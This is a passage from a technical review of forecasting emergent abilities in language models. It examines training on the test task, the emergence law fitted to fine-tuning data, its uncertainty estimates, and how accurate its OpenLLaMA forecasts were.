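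In artificial puzzles, the same team nudged the models' attention towards the correct pattern from the start. Training normally went through long plateaus with no progress, but with the nudge the models learned the task smoothly and almost at once. If fine-tuning supplies a missing pattern in this way, it teaches the model something new, but it may need so few parameters and so little data that a researcher who judges by parameter count could mistake it for revealing an existing ability. The two checkpoints in the copying experiment were at most 1,000 training steps apart, so the experiment does not show how long before the threshold the other parts are ready.

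The line between revealing knowledge and teaching it is also blurred for facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked a model as it was fine-tuned to match medical terms to their identifier codes. The model reached 100% accuracy on terms for which it had some latent knowledge before fine-tuning, and lower accuracy on the rest. Within the first group, it learned terms sooner when its latent knowledge of them was stronger. The paper suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a weak association more easily than it creates a new one.

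This graded picture is probably the most favourable one for the forecasting method. If pretraining gradually strengthens whatever a task depends on, a checkpoint should need steadily less help as its loss falls. The few-shot threshold would be the point where it needs almost none, and it would make sense to extrapolate to that point from checkpoints that need more. The irregular delays that Park and colleagues describe are the unfavourable case for the method.

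### Training on the test task

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning teaches the test format comes from finished models from many developers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's task during training, excluding training on the test's own questions, which is cheating. Some developers, including the Qwen team, add instructions with model answers to the pretraining text. The StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering. Others, including the developers of Gemma and Llama 3, chose their mixture of text partly by checking which mixtures led to better benchmark scores.

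Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so the team compared models from before and after November of that year. They tested 56 base models, meaning models without separate instruction training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Their formula is a hinge like the one Snell and colleagues use, but with the logarithm of training compute in place of loss:

score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

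Here C is pretraining compute, c is the point of emergence, α is the slope and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Moving the cut-off date between older and newer models by a few months made little difference.

The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Afterward, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and many went from chance to well above it. Scores still rose with compute, so the extra training did not make all models equal.

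Other changes between 2023 and 2024 could also explain the gap between old and new models, so the team created a similar gap on purpose. They fine-tuned one copy of each older model on the task data and left another copy unchanged. The fine-tuned copies outperformed the unchanged ones by slightly more than the newer models had outperformed the older ones. This lead also disappeared when the team fine-tuned both groups further.

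These results show that task-like training matters, but not whether it teaches the test format or the substance of the task. To separate the two, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the form of the questions. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, normally use a cloze format, in which the model never sees a list of options and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones in this format. When the team listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead, about the size of their lead on MMLU. This lead disappeared after all models had trained on multiple-choice questions. Newer models also lost their lead on MMLU when the team scored it in the cloze format.

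Newer models therefore don't seem to know much more than older ones for the same compute, but they are better at multiple-choice questions. The training data also supports this interpretation. According to Wang and Heckel, the questions used to prepare models for MMLU mainly test understanding of a given passage, and it is hard to see how they could teach law or medicine.

There is much less evidence on GSM8K that fine-tuning mainly teaches the test format. The answers are numbers, so models don't need to learn to answer with a letter, and the study did not change the form of the questions. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems could also teach a model a good deal of mathematics. Older and newer models scored equally after fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer models had seen more material of this kind in pretraining. It doesn't show whether they had learned a style of answer or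 better reasoning.

### How emergence fades

The same study tracked the point of emergence during fine-tuning, using only the older models. Before any task training, MMLU scores rose above chance at about 10²² FLOPs, roughly the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model in Pythia, an open family of models trained on a fixed, public collection of text. The threshold fell progressively during fine-tuning. After 64,000 examples it was about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a reduction of about 17 times, which is roughly the compute used to train the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. GSM8K showed a similar pattern.

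Fine-tuning also made the relationship between MMLU scores and the logarithm of compute more linear. A straight line explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards, because almost all of the models were now past the threshold and the curve no longer had a flat stretch. The cloze format also gave smoother curves on multiple-choice tests without any fine-tuning, but switching to the Brier score did not remove the sharp rise on MMLU.

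Surprisingly, the threshold was still moving after tens of thousands of examples. Donoway and colleagues' account implies that a model should very quickly pick up a habit as trivial as replying with a letter. But choosing between listed options and connecting the choice to its letter seems to be a real skill, which weak models learn slowly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention that small models are especially prone to choosing option A whatever the question.

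*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) traces how such skills develop during pretraining. The model could retrieve facts by completing a sentence or filling in a blank at 70,000 training steps, by answering an open question at 85,000 and by multiple choice at 99,000. Negated multiple-choice questions took until 868,000 steps. Learning a format did not make every fact retrievable in it. Once the model could handle multiple choice and had shown a fact in another format, it could pick out that fact by the expected step in only 72% of cases. A forecast of when a model will "know" something may therefore be far off if the model is tested with a different question format from the one the forecast was based on.

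### Rankings after equal preparation

If fine-tuning removes differences in preparation, the remaining differences between models should reflect the quality of the pretrained models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, a total of 1,464 runs, and compared the resulting rankings with the rankings of the models as released.

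They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Natural Questions Open, which requires short factual answers, had agreed least with the other 23 benchmarks, and its average τ with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

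Their most relevant result for emergence prediction is that, among base models, the ranking by loss before fine-tuning agreed well with the ranking by score after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The team measured loss on Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv texts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining. This result supports using loss to measure a model's strength in fine-tuning experiments, even across families with different pretraining data. For models with instruction training, the average τ was only 0.51, because that training tends to raise benchmark scores while making the loss on ordinary text worse. A forecaster should therefore start from base models.

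Three of the four tests that Snell and colleagues used for their main forecasts were also among the 24. Averaged over the three kinds of text, agreement between prior loss and later score was about 0.69 on CommonsenseQA, 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.73 on CoLA, all somewhat below average.

These findings seem to contradict those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that loss predicted fine-tuned results worse than chance. But their models were all the same size and differed only in training recipe. The models in the newer study range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and size differences that large usually outweigh differences in recipe. Neither study shows whether loss is precise enough for a forecast, because ranking models roughly is much easier than locating a threshold to within a tenth of a nat, especially when the later models have a different recipe.

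### When the pretraining mix changes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding task data late in pretraining helped a small model much more than a large one. Meta's developers added the training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder mathematics test, during annealing. In this final phase of pretraining, the learning rate falls to zero and the data includes more high-quality text. The model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24.0% on held-out GSM8K problems and 6.4% on held-out MATH problems, while the improvement for the model with 405 billion was negligible.

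Meta's explanation is that the largest model reasons well enough from a prompt to need no special examples. The difference could also be partly because a strong model has fewer mistakes left to correct, although that is less convincing for MATH than for the easier GSM8K. Either way, a small change in the data affected the weaker model much more. Forecasters of emergence work with weak models, whose scores may be the most sensitive to what the developer includes in the training data.

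Meta kept these training sets out of the data for its released models so that few-shot scores would remain meaningful. But it also tested candidate data mixtures on important benchmarks before choosing one, which can favour test-like text even if nobody adds it on purpose. Developers can also select such text deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that scores pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of the text.

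This limits which models a few-shot forecast applies to. In the study of 56 models, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, while the Qwen 1.5 models, which had instruction data in their pretraining mix, did much better for the same compute. After fine-tuning on the same data, both families followed nearly the same curve. Suppose a forecaster had used Pythia checkpoints to predict when models would pass MMLU's threshold from a prompt alone. Even a perfect forecast would have applied only to a larger model trained on Pythia's text. A model trained with added question-and-answer data could have passed the threshold much earlier, perhaps with little change in pretraining loss.

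The OpenLLaMA tests avoid this problem because the models share their pretraining text. When the text changes, new models are likely to pass few-shot thresholds sooner than a forecast from older models suggests, because developers have more reason to add task-like data than to remove it. If the ability is dangerous, a forecast that is too late is worse for policymakers than one that is too early.

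A threshold for fine-tuned models should be less sensitive to the pretraining data mix, because enough task training brings different model families onto similar scaling curves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend studying how fine-tuned models improve with scale, and suggest this may be preferable where safety is the concern. This approach measures what someone with suitable examples could get out of a model rather than its few-shot ability, and it requires enough of those examples.

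## Turning the shift into a forecast: the emergence law

To turn the movement of the elbow into a forecast, Snell and colleagues fit a curve that gives the elbow for any amount of fine-tuning data, then extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. They call the curve an emergence law, and its formula is

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the pretraining loss at the elbow after fine-tuning on D examples. Each task has its own fitted constants k, α and C. C is the elbow for a single example, since log 1 is 0. k and α determine how the elbow moves as D grows. The logarithm can have any base, because changing it only rescales k.

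### Fitting the law

The experiment produces scores, and each elbow has to be worked out from several of them. One could fit a separate hinge for each data amount and then draw the law through the resulting elbows. The trouble is that very few checkpoints rise above the floor after fine-tuning on the smallest subsets, so those hinges would be unreliable. Snell and colleagues instead put the law inside the hinge:

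Perf = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

They then fit A, B, k, α and C together to all the runs for a task. On MMLU, fitting a separate hinge for each of the seven data amounts would take 21 constants instead of five.

The fit minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual scores, with each run weighted in inverse proportion to its number of examples. The weighting favours small subsets because the forecast concerns the low-data end of the curve. If the formula is only roughly right, an error at 7,000 examples matters less than one at 200. On GSM8K, a run on 1/32 of the data counts 32 times as much as a run on all of it. Across all the fine-tuning runs, the three smallest subsets carry about 83% of the weight and the full dataset 0.6%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on small samples, which are also the noisiest.

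The team can also add the few-shot scores of the same weak checkpoints. These scores are all close to chance, but they still carry information. If the law put the few-shot elbow at too high a loss, it would predict that some of these checkpoints score above chance, and they don't. When the team includes them, it also adds the constant Δ for the slightly higher floor of fine-tuned models:

Perf = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B + Δ · F

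F is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a prompted one. For prompted models, D equals the low-data limit, D0, which Snell and colleagues set to the number of examples in the prompt.

Finding the best constants takes a wide search because the hinge is flat above its elbow. If a trial set of constants puts every elbow below the losses of all the checkpoints, small changes to k, α or C leave the predicted scores unchanged, so an optimizer can't use gradients to improve them. The team therefore began with a grid of about 3.8 million combinations of the five main constants. They kept the 100,000 that fitted best and ran L-BFGS from each one. L-BFGS is a standard optimizer that uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the error surface curves. The team used the best result from these runs as the final fit.

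The choice of starting points can change the fitted law. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, refitted a pretraining law from different starting points. On one dataset most choices gave very similar laws, but on another the results differed, and starting from the full grid gave the law furthest from the published one. The grid for the emergence law is also coarse where the curve is steep. Its smallest non-zero k is 0.05, which with α = 4 would put the elbow for 7,473 examples above 300 nats. L-BFGS therefore has to reach any steep curve from starting points that fit it badly, so running it 100,000 times is a reasonable precaution.

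### Reading off the forecast

The forecast is E(D0), the value of the fitted curve at the number of examples in the prompt. As an example with invented constants, suppose that C = 2.0, k = 0.0001 and α = 4, with natural logarithms, and that scores rise by 50 points per nat from a floor of 2%. The data amounts come from GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems and a six-example prompt.

| Examples (D) | Elbow E(D), in nats | Predicted score of a checkpoint with loss 2.0 |
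|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.0% |
| 6 (the prompt) | 2.001 | 2.1% |
| 12 | 2.004 | 2.2% |
| 60 | 2.028 | 3.4% |
| 234 (1/32 of the data) | 2.089 | 6.4% |
| 7,473 (all the data) | 2.633 | 33.6% |

In the row for 234 examples, the natural logarithm of 234 is 5.455, and its fourth power is about 886. Multiplying that by 0.0001 gives 0.089, which is added to 2.0. Fine-tuning on all the data moves the elbow by more than 0.6 nats, but almost all of that movement happens at the larger example counts. Between one example and sixty, the elbow moves by less than 0.03 nats.

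The forecaster has runs only for the last two rows and the subsets between them. The forecast of 2.001 comes from extending the curve from 234 examples down to six. This forecast hardly depends on whether D0 is 1, 6 or 12, because a power of a logarithm levels off as D approaches 1 when α is greater than 1. With α = 1, the elbow would move the same distance with every doubling of the data, and the choice of D0 would matter much more.

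### How the uncertainty is estimated

To estimate how far off the best fit might be, Snell and colleagues also sampled other sets of constants that fit nearly as well. The probability of sampling a set is proportional to exp(−misfit/T), where the misfit is the fitting error and T is a setting called the temperature. The prior is uniform, so no set of constants starts out more likely than another. Four sampling runs, each starting from the best fit, produced 100,000 samples in total. Each sample implies a few-shot elbow, and the middle 90% of these elbows form the uncertainty interval.

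The width of this interval depends on T. Suppose that moving the elbow by 0.05 nats raises the misfit by 0.0001. With T = 0.0001, the moved elbow is 37% as probable as the best one. With T = 0.00001, it is 0.005% as probable, so the sampler would almost never draw it. For a bell-shaped distribution, a tenfold change in T changes the width by a factor of about 3.2.

In an ordinary statistical model, the noise in the scores would determine T. Snell and colleagues chose it by hand, because without adjustment the sampler drifted to very implausible constants. They tried seven values from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ and took the largest at which the samples still peaked around the best fit. This keeps the sampler stable, but it doesn't ensure that a 90% interval contains the true elbow 90% of the time.

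The team also checked the intervals by bootstrapping, which needs no temperature. They drew 1,000 random resamples of their runs, refitted the law to each and looked at the spread of the forecasts. They describe the sampled and bootstrap intervals as similar, which is true of MMLU. But the sampled interval is more than three times as wide as the bootstrap interval on GSM8K, and less than half as wide on CommonsenseQA.

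### What the forecast assumes

Besides the premise that checkpoints with equal loss behave alike, the forecast needs three more:

- One slope and one floor describe the scores after fine-tuning on any amount of data.
- The curve E(D) keeps its shape below the smallest subset that the team measured.
- A model prompted with N examples has the same threshold as one fine-tuned on N examples.

If all of these hold, the few-shot threshold is E(N).

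### One slope and one floor

The shared slope matters most where few checkpoints have passed the elbow. In the invented example, the checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 scores 6.4% after fine-tuning on 234 examples, which is 4.4 points above the floor. A slope of 50 points per nat puts the elbow 0.089 nats above that checkpoint's loss, at 2.089. If small subsets gave a gentler slope of 25 points per nat, the same score would put the elbow at about 2.18. An error in the slope therefore shifts the estimated elbow, and the shift is largest at the data amounts that carry the most weight. Having several checkpoints past the elbow reduces the problem, because their scores then show the slope directly.

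The premise applies only to fine-tuned models. Few-shot scores could rise at a different rate without making the forecast wrong, because it predicts only where the rise begins. The shared floor is probably the safer half of the premise, since even a small subset is enough to show which answer is most common.

Some evidence comes from helping weak models in a different way, by showing them part of a worked solution. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the solution models saw and fitted one formula, with one slope and one floor, to every amount of help. Its predictions missed the measured accuracies by 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points on average, depending on how they hid the rest of the solution. Separate curves for each model and level of help missed by 1.6 to 1.8 points, but used between 42 and 102 constants, compared with six for the joint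 formula. A common shape therefore seems to be a fair approximation, with a modest loss of accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues add that it suits some combinations of model family and hint better than others. They treat fine-tuning data as another form of adjustable help but did not test whether a common shape holds for it.

### Below the smallest subset

The law has to extrapolate from subsets of a few hundred examples to prompts with five to seven, with no measurements in between.

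In the invented example, the curve becomes steadily flatter towards the low end. If it stopped flattening at 234 examples and continued downwards at its average slope between 234 and 934 examples, the elbow at six examples would be 1.744 instead of 2.001. This 0.26-nat difference is more than twice the error that Snell and colleagues allow in a successful forecast, and no run in the experiment would reveal it.

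There is independent evidence that fine-tuning curves do flatten when data is scarce. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on translation, summarisation and instruction-following, with datasets that doubled in size from 200 examples to 1.6 million. With little data, the loss on the task fell slowly. It then fell faster and settled into the usual power law. Their formula for the loss is

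loss = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

in which E is the lowest loss the model could reach with unlimited data, not the point of emergence. The term D_l represents what the model had already learned about the task in pretraining. For example, if D_l = 50 and β = 0.5, going from 200 to 800 examples increases the bottom of the fraction by 22%, while going from 12,800 to 51,200 increases it by 69%. New examples make little difference until they outweigh what the model already knows. With the same number of constants, this formula had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for a standard power law.

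This supports a curve that levels off. But the turn from slow to fast improvement came at different data sizes for different models and tasks, so measurements on one side of the turn may not predict the other side well. Lin and colleagues measured loss on the task, which does not necessarily change with the elbow. Their smallest datasets had 200 examples, so they too did not measure the range between the number of examples in a prompt and a few hundred.

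### Prompting as fine-tuning on a few examples

Snell and colleagues tested how much the choice of D0 matters by setting it to 1, N, 2N and 10N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt. N generally gave the best forecasts, and the choice made little difference as long as D0 stayed below about 10N. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. This insensitivity is useful to forecasters, but it follows from the flat lower end of the fitted curve. Any steeply bending curve of this form would produce it, whether or not prompting has anything in common with fine-tuning.

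The MMLU elbow barely moved between zero and five prompt examples. This is consistent with treating prompt examples as equivalent to fine-tuning examples, because the law also predicts almost no movement over that range. In the invented example, fine-tuning on one example and on six gives elbows only 0.001 nats apart. However, the MMLU result would look the same if prompts and fine-tuning worked in unrelated ways. Prompts with hundreds of examples would be a better test, because the law predicts a visible shift at that point, to 2.089 nats in the invented example.

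The forecast needs only a weaker premise, that the few-shot threshold lies where the fine-tuning curve levels off. Even this is not obvious, because a model fine-tuned on very little data is nearly the original model, so the curve should approach the zero-shot threshold. On MMLU, the zero-shot and few-shot thresholds are about the same. They could differ on GSM8K, where the few-shot prompt also shows the model how to write out its reasoning before answering. Snell and colleagues report a comparison of zero and five examples only for MMLU.

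Evidence from outside emergence prediction suggests that the number of examples in a prompt can greatly affect performance. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five finished models and scored each from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 with no examples, 0.86 with one and 0.55 with eight, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B did best with none. These models could already do the task well, and each score is based on 200 questions, so the results are little help in locating a threshold. But they show that a prompt can help or harm performance in ways that a smooth function of D does not describe.

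A prompt may also be worth more training examples than it contains. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) compared fine-tuning a model with the task worded as a prompt to fine-tuning it with a separate classifier added. The prompt helped on almost every task, and was worth hundreds of extra training examples on average. If a few-shot prompt brought a similar benefit, the right D0 might be in the hundreds, and the forecast in the invented example would rise by nearly 0.09 nats. This probably overstates the danger, because OpenLLaMA models fine-tuned to write out answers do not have to learn a new classifier from scratch.

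Some researchers have proposed a much stronger link, in which a model reading examples in its prompt is in effect performing gradient descent on them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested this on LLaMA-7B in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order cannot matter, but shuffling eight examples in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities. The two methods also changed the model's outputs in different ways. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Emergence prediction doesn't require this equivalence, because two different processes could still begin to work at the same pretraining loss. But the theory can't be used to support the premise either, and the case for the premise rests mainly on whether the forecasts are accurate.

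### Choosing the formula

The theory of language models does not require a power of a logarithm. Snell and colleagues compared their log power law with a plain power law, k · D^α + C, and with a version of the log power law without Δ and the few-shot scores. The full law generally gave the most accurate forecasts. Forecasts were less accurate without the logarithm, but removing Δ made only a small difference.

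Two formulas can fit the data almost equally well and still give different forecasts. In the invented example, a plain power law with k = 0.01444, α = 0.437 and C = 1.932 gives almost the same elbows as the log power law at 234, 934 and 3,737 examples. With the full dataset, the two differ by 0.011 nats. At six examples, the plain power law gives 1.964 nats and the log power law gives 2.001. With noisy scores, a researcher would struggle to choose between them on fit alone.

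Snell and colleagues chose between formulas by testing which one forecasts better, which is the best way to choose. But they compared the formulas on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, the same four tasks on which they report the method's accuracy, so the reported errors may be somewhat smaller than a forecaster should expect on a new task. Four tasks are also few for comparing formulas, because even if two formulas were equally good, one of them would win on all four tasks one time in eight.

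Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, kept these steps further apart. They compared two formulas for the loss after fine-tuning, one that multiplies the effects of model size and fine-tuning data and one that adds them. On English–German translation, the multiplying formula had an average error of 0.0048 on held-out model sizes and data amounts, against 0.0079 for the adding one. They then applied the multiplying formula to English–Chinese translation and to summarisation. The emergence law would have been more convincing if it had been chosen on two tasks and tested on two others, although a choice based on so few tasks would have been less reliable.

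*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* later fitted an emergence law to results on a new task, SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. The fit accounted for 95% of the variation for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-14B. These figures suggest that the formula is flexible, but they are weaker evidence that it can forecast, because the example of the two power laws shows that a near-perfect fit does not determine how the curve continues.

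Powers of logarithms have appeared in scaling research before. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on increasing amounts of text and fine-tuned them to translate. Translation quality followed (log(A · D^α))^β, where D is the amount of pretraining text, while the loss on the translation task followed a plain power law. This held when the pretraining text suited the languages of the task. With less suitable text, quality sometimes fell as pretraining continued, even though the loss kept improving.

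Their formula has a constant inside the logarithm. The emergence law has none, so it always levels off at exactly one example, and its forecast depends on what counts as one unit of data. A plain power law does not have this problem, because counting in tokens instead of examples only changes k. If each example in the invented case were 100 tokens long, fitting the log power law to tokens with the same elbows (234, 934 and 3,737 examples) would move the forecast from 2.001 to about 1.985. The change is small, but it shows that part of the forecast comes from the convention of counting examples, which treats one CoLA sentence and one GSM8K problem with its full solution as the same amount of data.

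### An earlier trade between data and scale

The idea of exchanging fine-tuning data for a stronger model is older than emergence prediction. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They asked how much extra Python an untrained model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that when Python data was scarce it followed

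D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. The exponents were α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Multiplying the model's size by 10 therefore raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, and multiplying the fine-tuning data by 100 raises it by 2.3. A tenfold larger model was worth about as much as a hundredfold more fine-tuning data.

Hernandez and colleagues also extended their law to prompts by treating the examples in a prompt as if the model had been fine-tuned on them, the same step that Snell and colleagues take with D0. For a model as large as GPT-3, they estimated that pretraining on text was equivalent to 370 million characters of Python when D_F was a single character, their stand-in for no examples. Three hundred characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8. They called the calculation speculative, partly because it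 went five orders of magnitude below their smallest dataset.

Both laws have trouble with a prompt that has no examples, because D_T is then zero in one and log D is undefined in the other. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds one to the number of pretraining tokens so that its formula still works for a model with no pretraining. Similarly, using log(D + 1) in the emergence law would make it work for a prompt with no examples, and the elbow for that prompt would be C.

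Unlike emergence prediction, the older work had no threshold to locate. It measured loss on Python, which improved smoothly with model size and data from the start, so even the smallest models helped to show the trend. The two laws also differ in shape. If an ability appeared whenever D_T reached some fixed level, then each time the fine-tuning data doubled, the required model size would shrink by the same factor, all the way down to a single character of data, and over a short range of model sizes the elbow would move by roughly equal steps in loss. The emergence law can describe that pattern with α = 1, but its forecasts are insensitive to D0 only when α is well above 1.

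## How accurate the forecasts were and how far ahead they reached

Snell and colleagues tested the emergence law on existing models by fitting it only to the 3B OpenLLaMA checkpoints and holding out the 7B and 13B models to check its forecasts. All four forecasts succeeded, meaning they came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, which was the few-shot elbow fitted to all three sizes.

| Task | Forecast E | True E | Error | 90% interval, sampling | 90% interval, bootstrap |
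|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.978–2.036 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.818–1.871 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.723–1.863 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.738–1.798 |

A forecast above the true value is too early, because it has the ability emerging in weaker models than it actually does. The forecasts for GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA were slightly early. The CoLA forecast was late and had the largest error.

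GSM8K was easier to forecast than the other tasks because three of the 3B checkpoints were already past its true threshold. For the other tasks, the threshold lay beyond the last checkpoint, so it had to be extrapolated.

### How strict is 0.1 nats?

A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives the correct token only about 10% more probability on average, but achieving that reduction takes much more compute. For their later forecast on APPS, Snell and colleagues took the losses of Meta's LLaMA 2 models from a published graph: 1.75 for 7 billion parameters, 1.675 for 13 billion, 1.575 for 34 billion and 1.5 for 70 billion. The 13B and 34B models differ by 0.1 nats, exactly the permitted error. Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens, so the larger one took 2.6 times as much compute.

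The tolerance also applies in both directions. A forecast that put a threshold at the level of the 34B model would count as a success even if the 13B model already had the ability or the 70B model still fell slightly short of it. The 13B and 70B models differ in size by more than a factor of five.

The errors were smaller than the tolerance. Converted to compute at the same rate, they are factors of about 1.03 on CommonsenseQA, 1.2 on GSM8K, 1.5 on MMLU and 1.9 on CoLA. The conversions are rough because OpenLLaMA was trained on different text and its thresholds are at higher losses, where extra compute usually reduces loss faster.

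The success criterion is also loose compared with the spread of the true thresholds. All four thresholds lie between 1.814 and 1.984 nats, a range of 0.17, while the band that counts as success is 0.2 nats wide. A constant forecast of 1.90 would have met the criterion on every task.

A forecaster could not have known in advance to guess a loss of 1.90, but could have guessed that each ability would appear at a loss slightly below that of the best model so far. Snell and colleagues report no such baseline, but their results partly show how it would have performed. The final 3B checkpoint had passed the GSM8K threshold but not the other three, so its loss was between 1.833 and 1.984. Wherever it lay in that range, a guess 0.07 nats lower would have been within 0.1 nats of the true threshold on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA. The 0.07 margin comes from hindsight, and a different one might have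 failed. Still, forecasts within 0.1 nats on those three tasks are only weak evidence that the emergence law improves on a sensible guess.

The size of the errors is better evidence. The law's average error was 0.033 nats. Guessing 1.83 nats for every task, the best single guess in hindsight, gives an average error of 0.044, but almost all of that error comes from GSM8K. On the other three tasks, the guess's average error is 0.007 nats and the law's is 0.036. The law correctly predicted that GSM8K would emerge well before the other three, but it ranked those three in the reverse of their true order. Their thresholds are within 0.02 nats of one another, so the wrong order matters little in practice. However, the evidence that the law can tell an early ability from a late one therefore comes only from GSM8K, the one task with checkpoints on both sides of the threshold.

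Four tasks are a small sample for judging any forecasting method. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* later extended the method to SWE-bench, but the errors it reports measure how closely the law fits the scores, so it does not add a fifth test of forecasting.

### Do the intervals contain the truth?

The 90% intervals contained the true threshold on only two of the four tasks, under both methods of estimating uncertainty. The miss on MMLU was slight, with the true threshold 0.004 nats below the bootstrap interval and 0.011 nats below the sampled one. On CoLA, the true threshold was 0.035 nats above the bootstrap interval, more than half that interval's width, and 0.029 nats above the sampled one.

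If the intervals were sound and the tasks independent, two or more misses in four would happen only about 5% of the time. This suggests that the intervals miss too often, but four cases are too few to tell how often they would miss in general. The sampled interval for GSM8K is also odd because its upper end, 2.003, is below the best fit of 2.006, even though the team chose the temperature to keep the samples centred on the best fit.

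The intervals are probably too narrow, because neither method accounts for the possibility that the curve has a different shape below the smallest subset or that another pretraining run would have had a different threshold. The true threshold is itself a fitted number, and the team gives no interval for it.

Forecasters can set the width of an interval from past errors. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for two-layer models learning to continue a repeated sequence. A particular attention pattern forms in these models before the ability appears, and Howe used the time the pattern formed to forecast when the ability would appear. Howe set the width of a 90% interval from the errors on 15 training runs, and the interval then contained the outcome in all 15 further runs. It also contained the outcome in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the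 training text, and in 9 out of 10 with a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the pattern and the ability, so an interval that has passed several tests can still fail when the training recipe changes.

Howe could train dozens of tiny models and observe dozens of outcomes. A forecaster working across model sizes gets only one threshold per task from each model family, so would need many more than four tasks to calibrate an interval this way.

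### Forecasting from weaker models

The main forecasts used every 3B checkpoint. To test how far ahead the method could forecast, Snell and colleagues repeated the fit without the last one, two, three and four checkpoints, using the same definition of success. They calculated the lead by dividing the compute of the first model past the threshold by the compute of the strongest checkpoint in the successful fit that left out the most checkpoints.

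| Strongest 3B checkpoint used (tokens seen) | GSM8K error | MMLU error | CommonsenseQA error | CoLA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion (none withheld) | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 839 billion | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 629 billion | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 419 billion | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 210 billion | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |
| **Reported lead** | **3.9 times** | **4.3 times** | **1.9 times** | **2.3 times** |

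Six of the 16 fits with checkpoints withheld succeeded. MMLU is the clearest case. Its error stayed below 0.1 nats even when the strongest remaining checkpoint had used only about 10²² FLOPs, while the first model past the threshold used about 5 × 10²². The method failed when one more checkpoint was withheld.

On CommonsenseQA, removing one of the nine checkpoints raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, so the near-perfect main forecast must be partly due to luck. Removing the weakest checkpoints could raise the error just as much. The CommonsenseQA error was 0.075 with the last six checkpoints and 1.165 with the last five, whereas on MMLU the last three were enough for an error of 0.013.

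A forecaster could recognise the worst of these failures without knowing the true loss. An error of 2.308 nats on MMLU means that the forecast was either below zero, which is impossible for a loss, or above 4, which is far worse than the loss of models the forecaster had already seen fail. Smaller failures would be harder to detect. When the team withheld two checkpoints on CommonsenseQA, the forecast missed by 0.102 nats, but the middle 90% of the sampled forecasts had errors between 0.098 and 0.104, so the spread of the forecasts didn't reveal the error.

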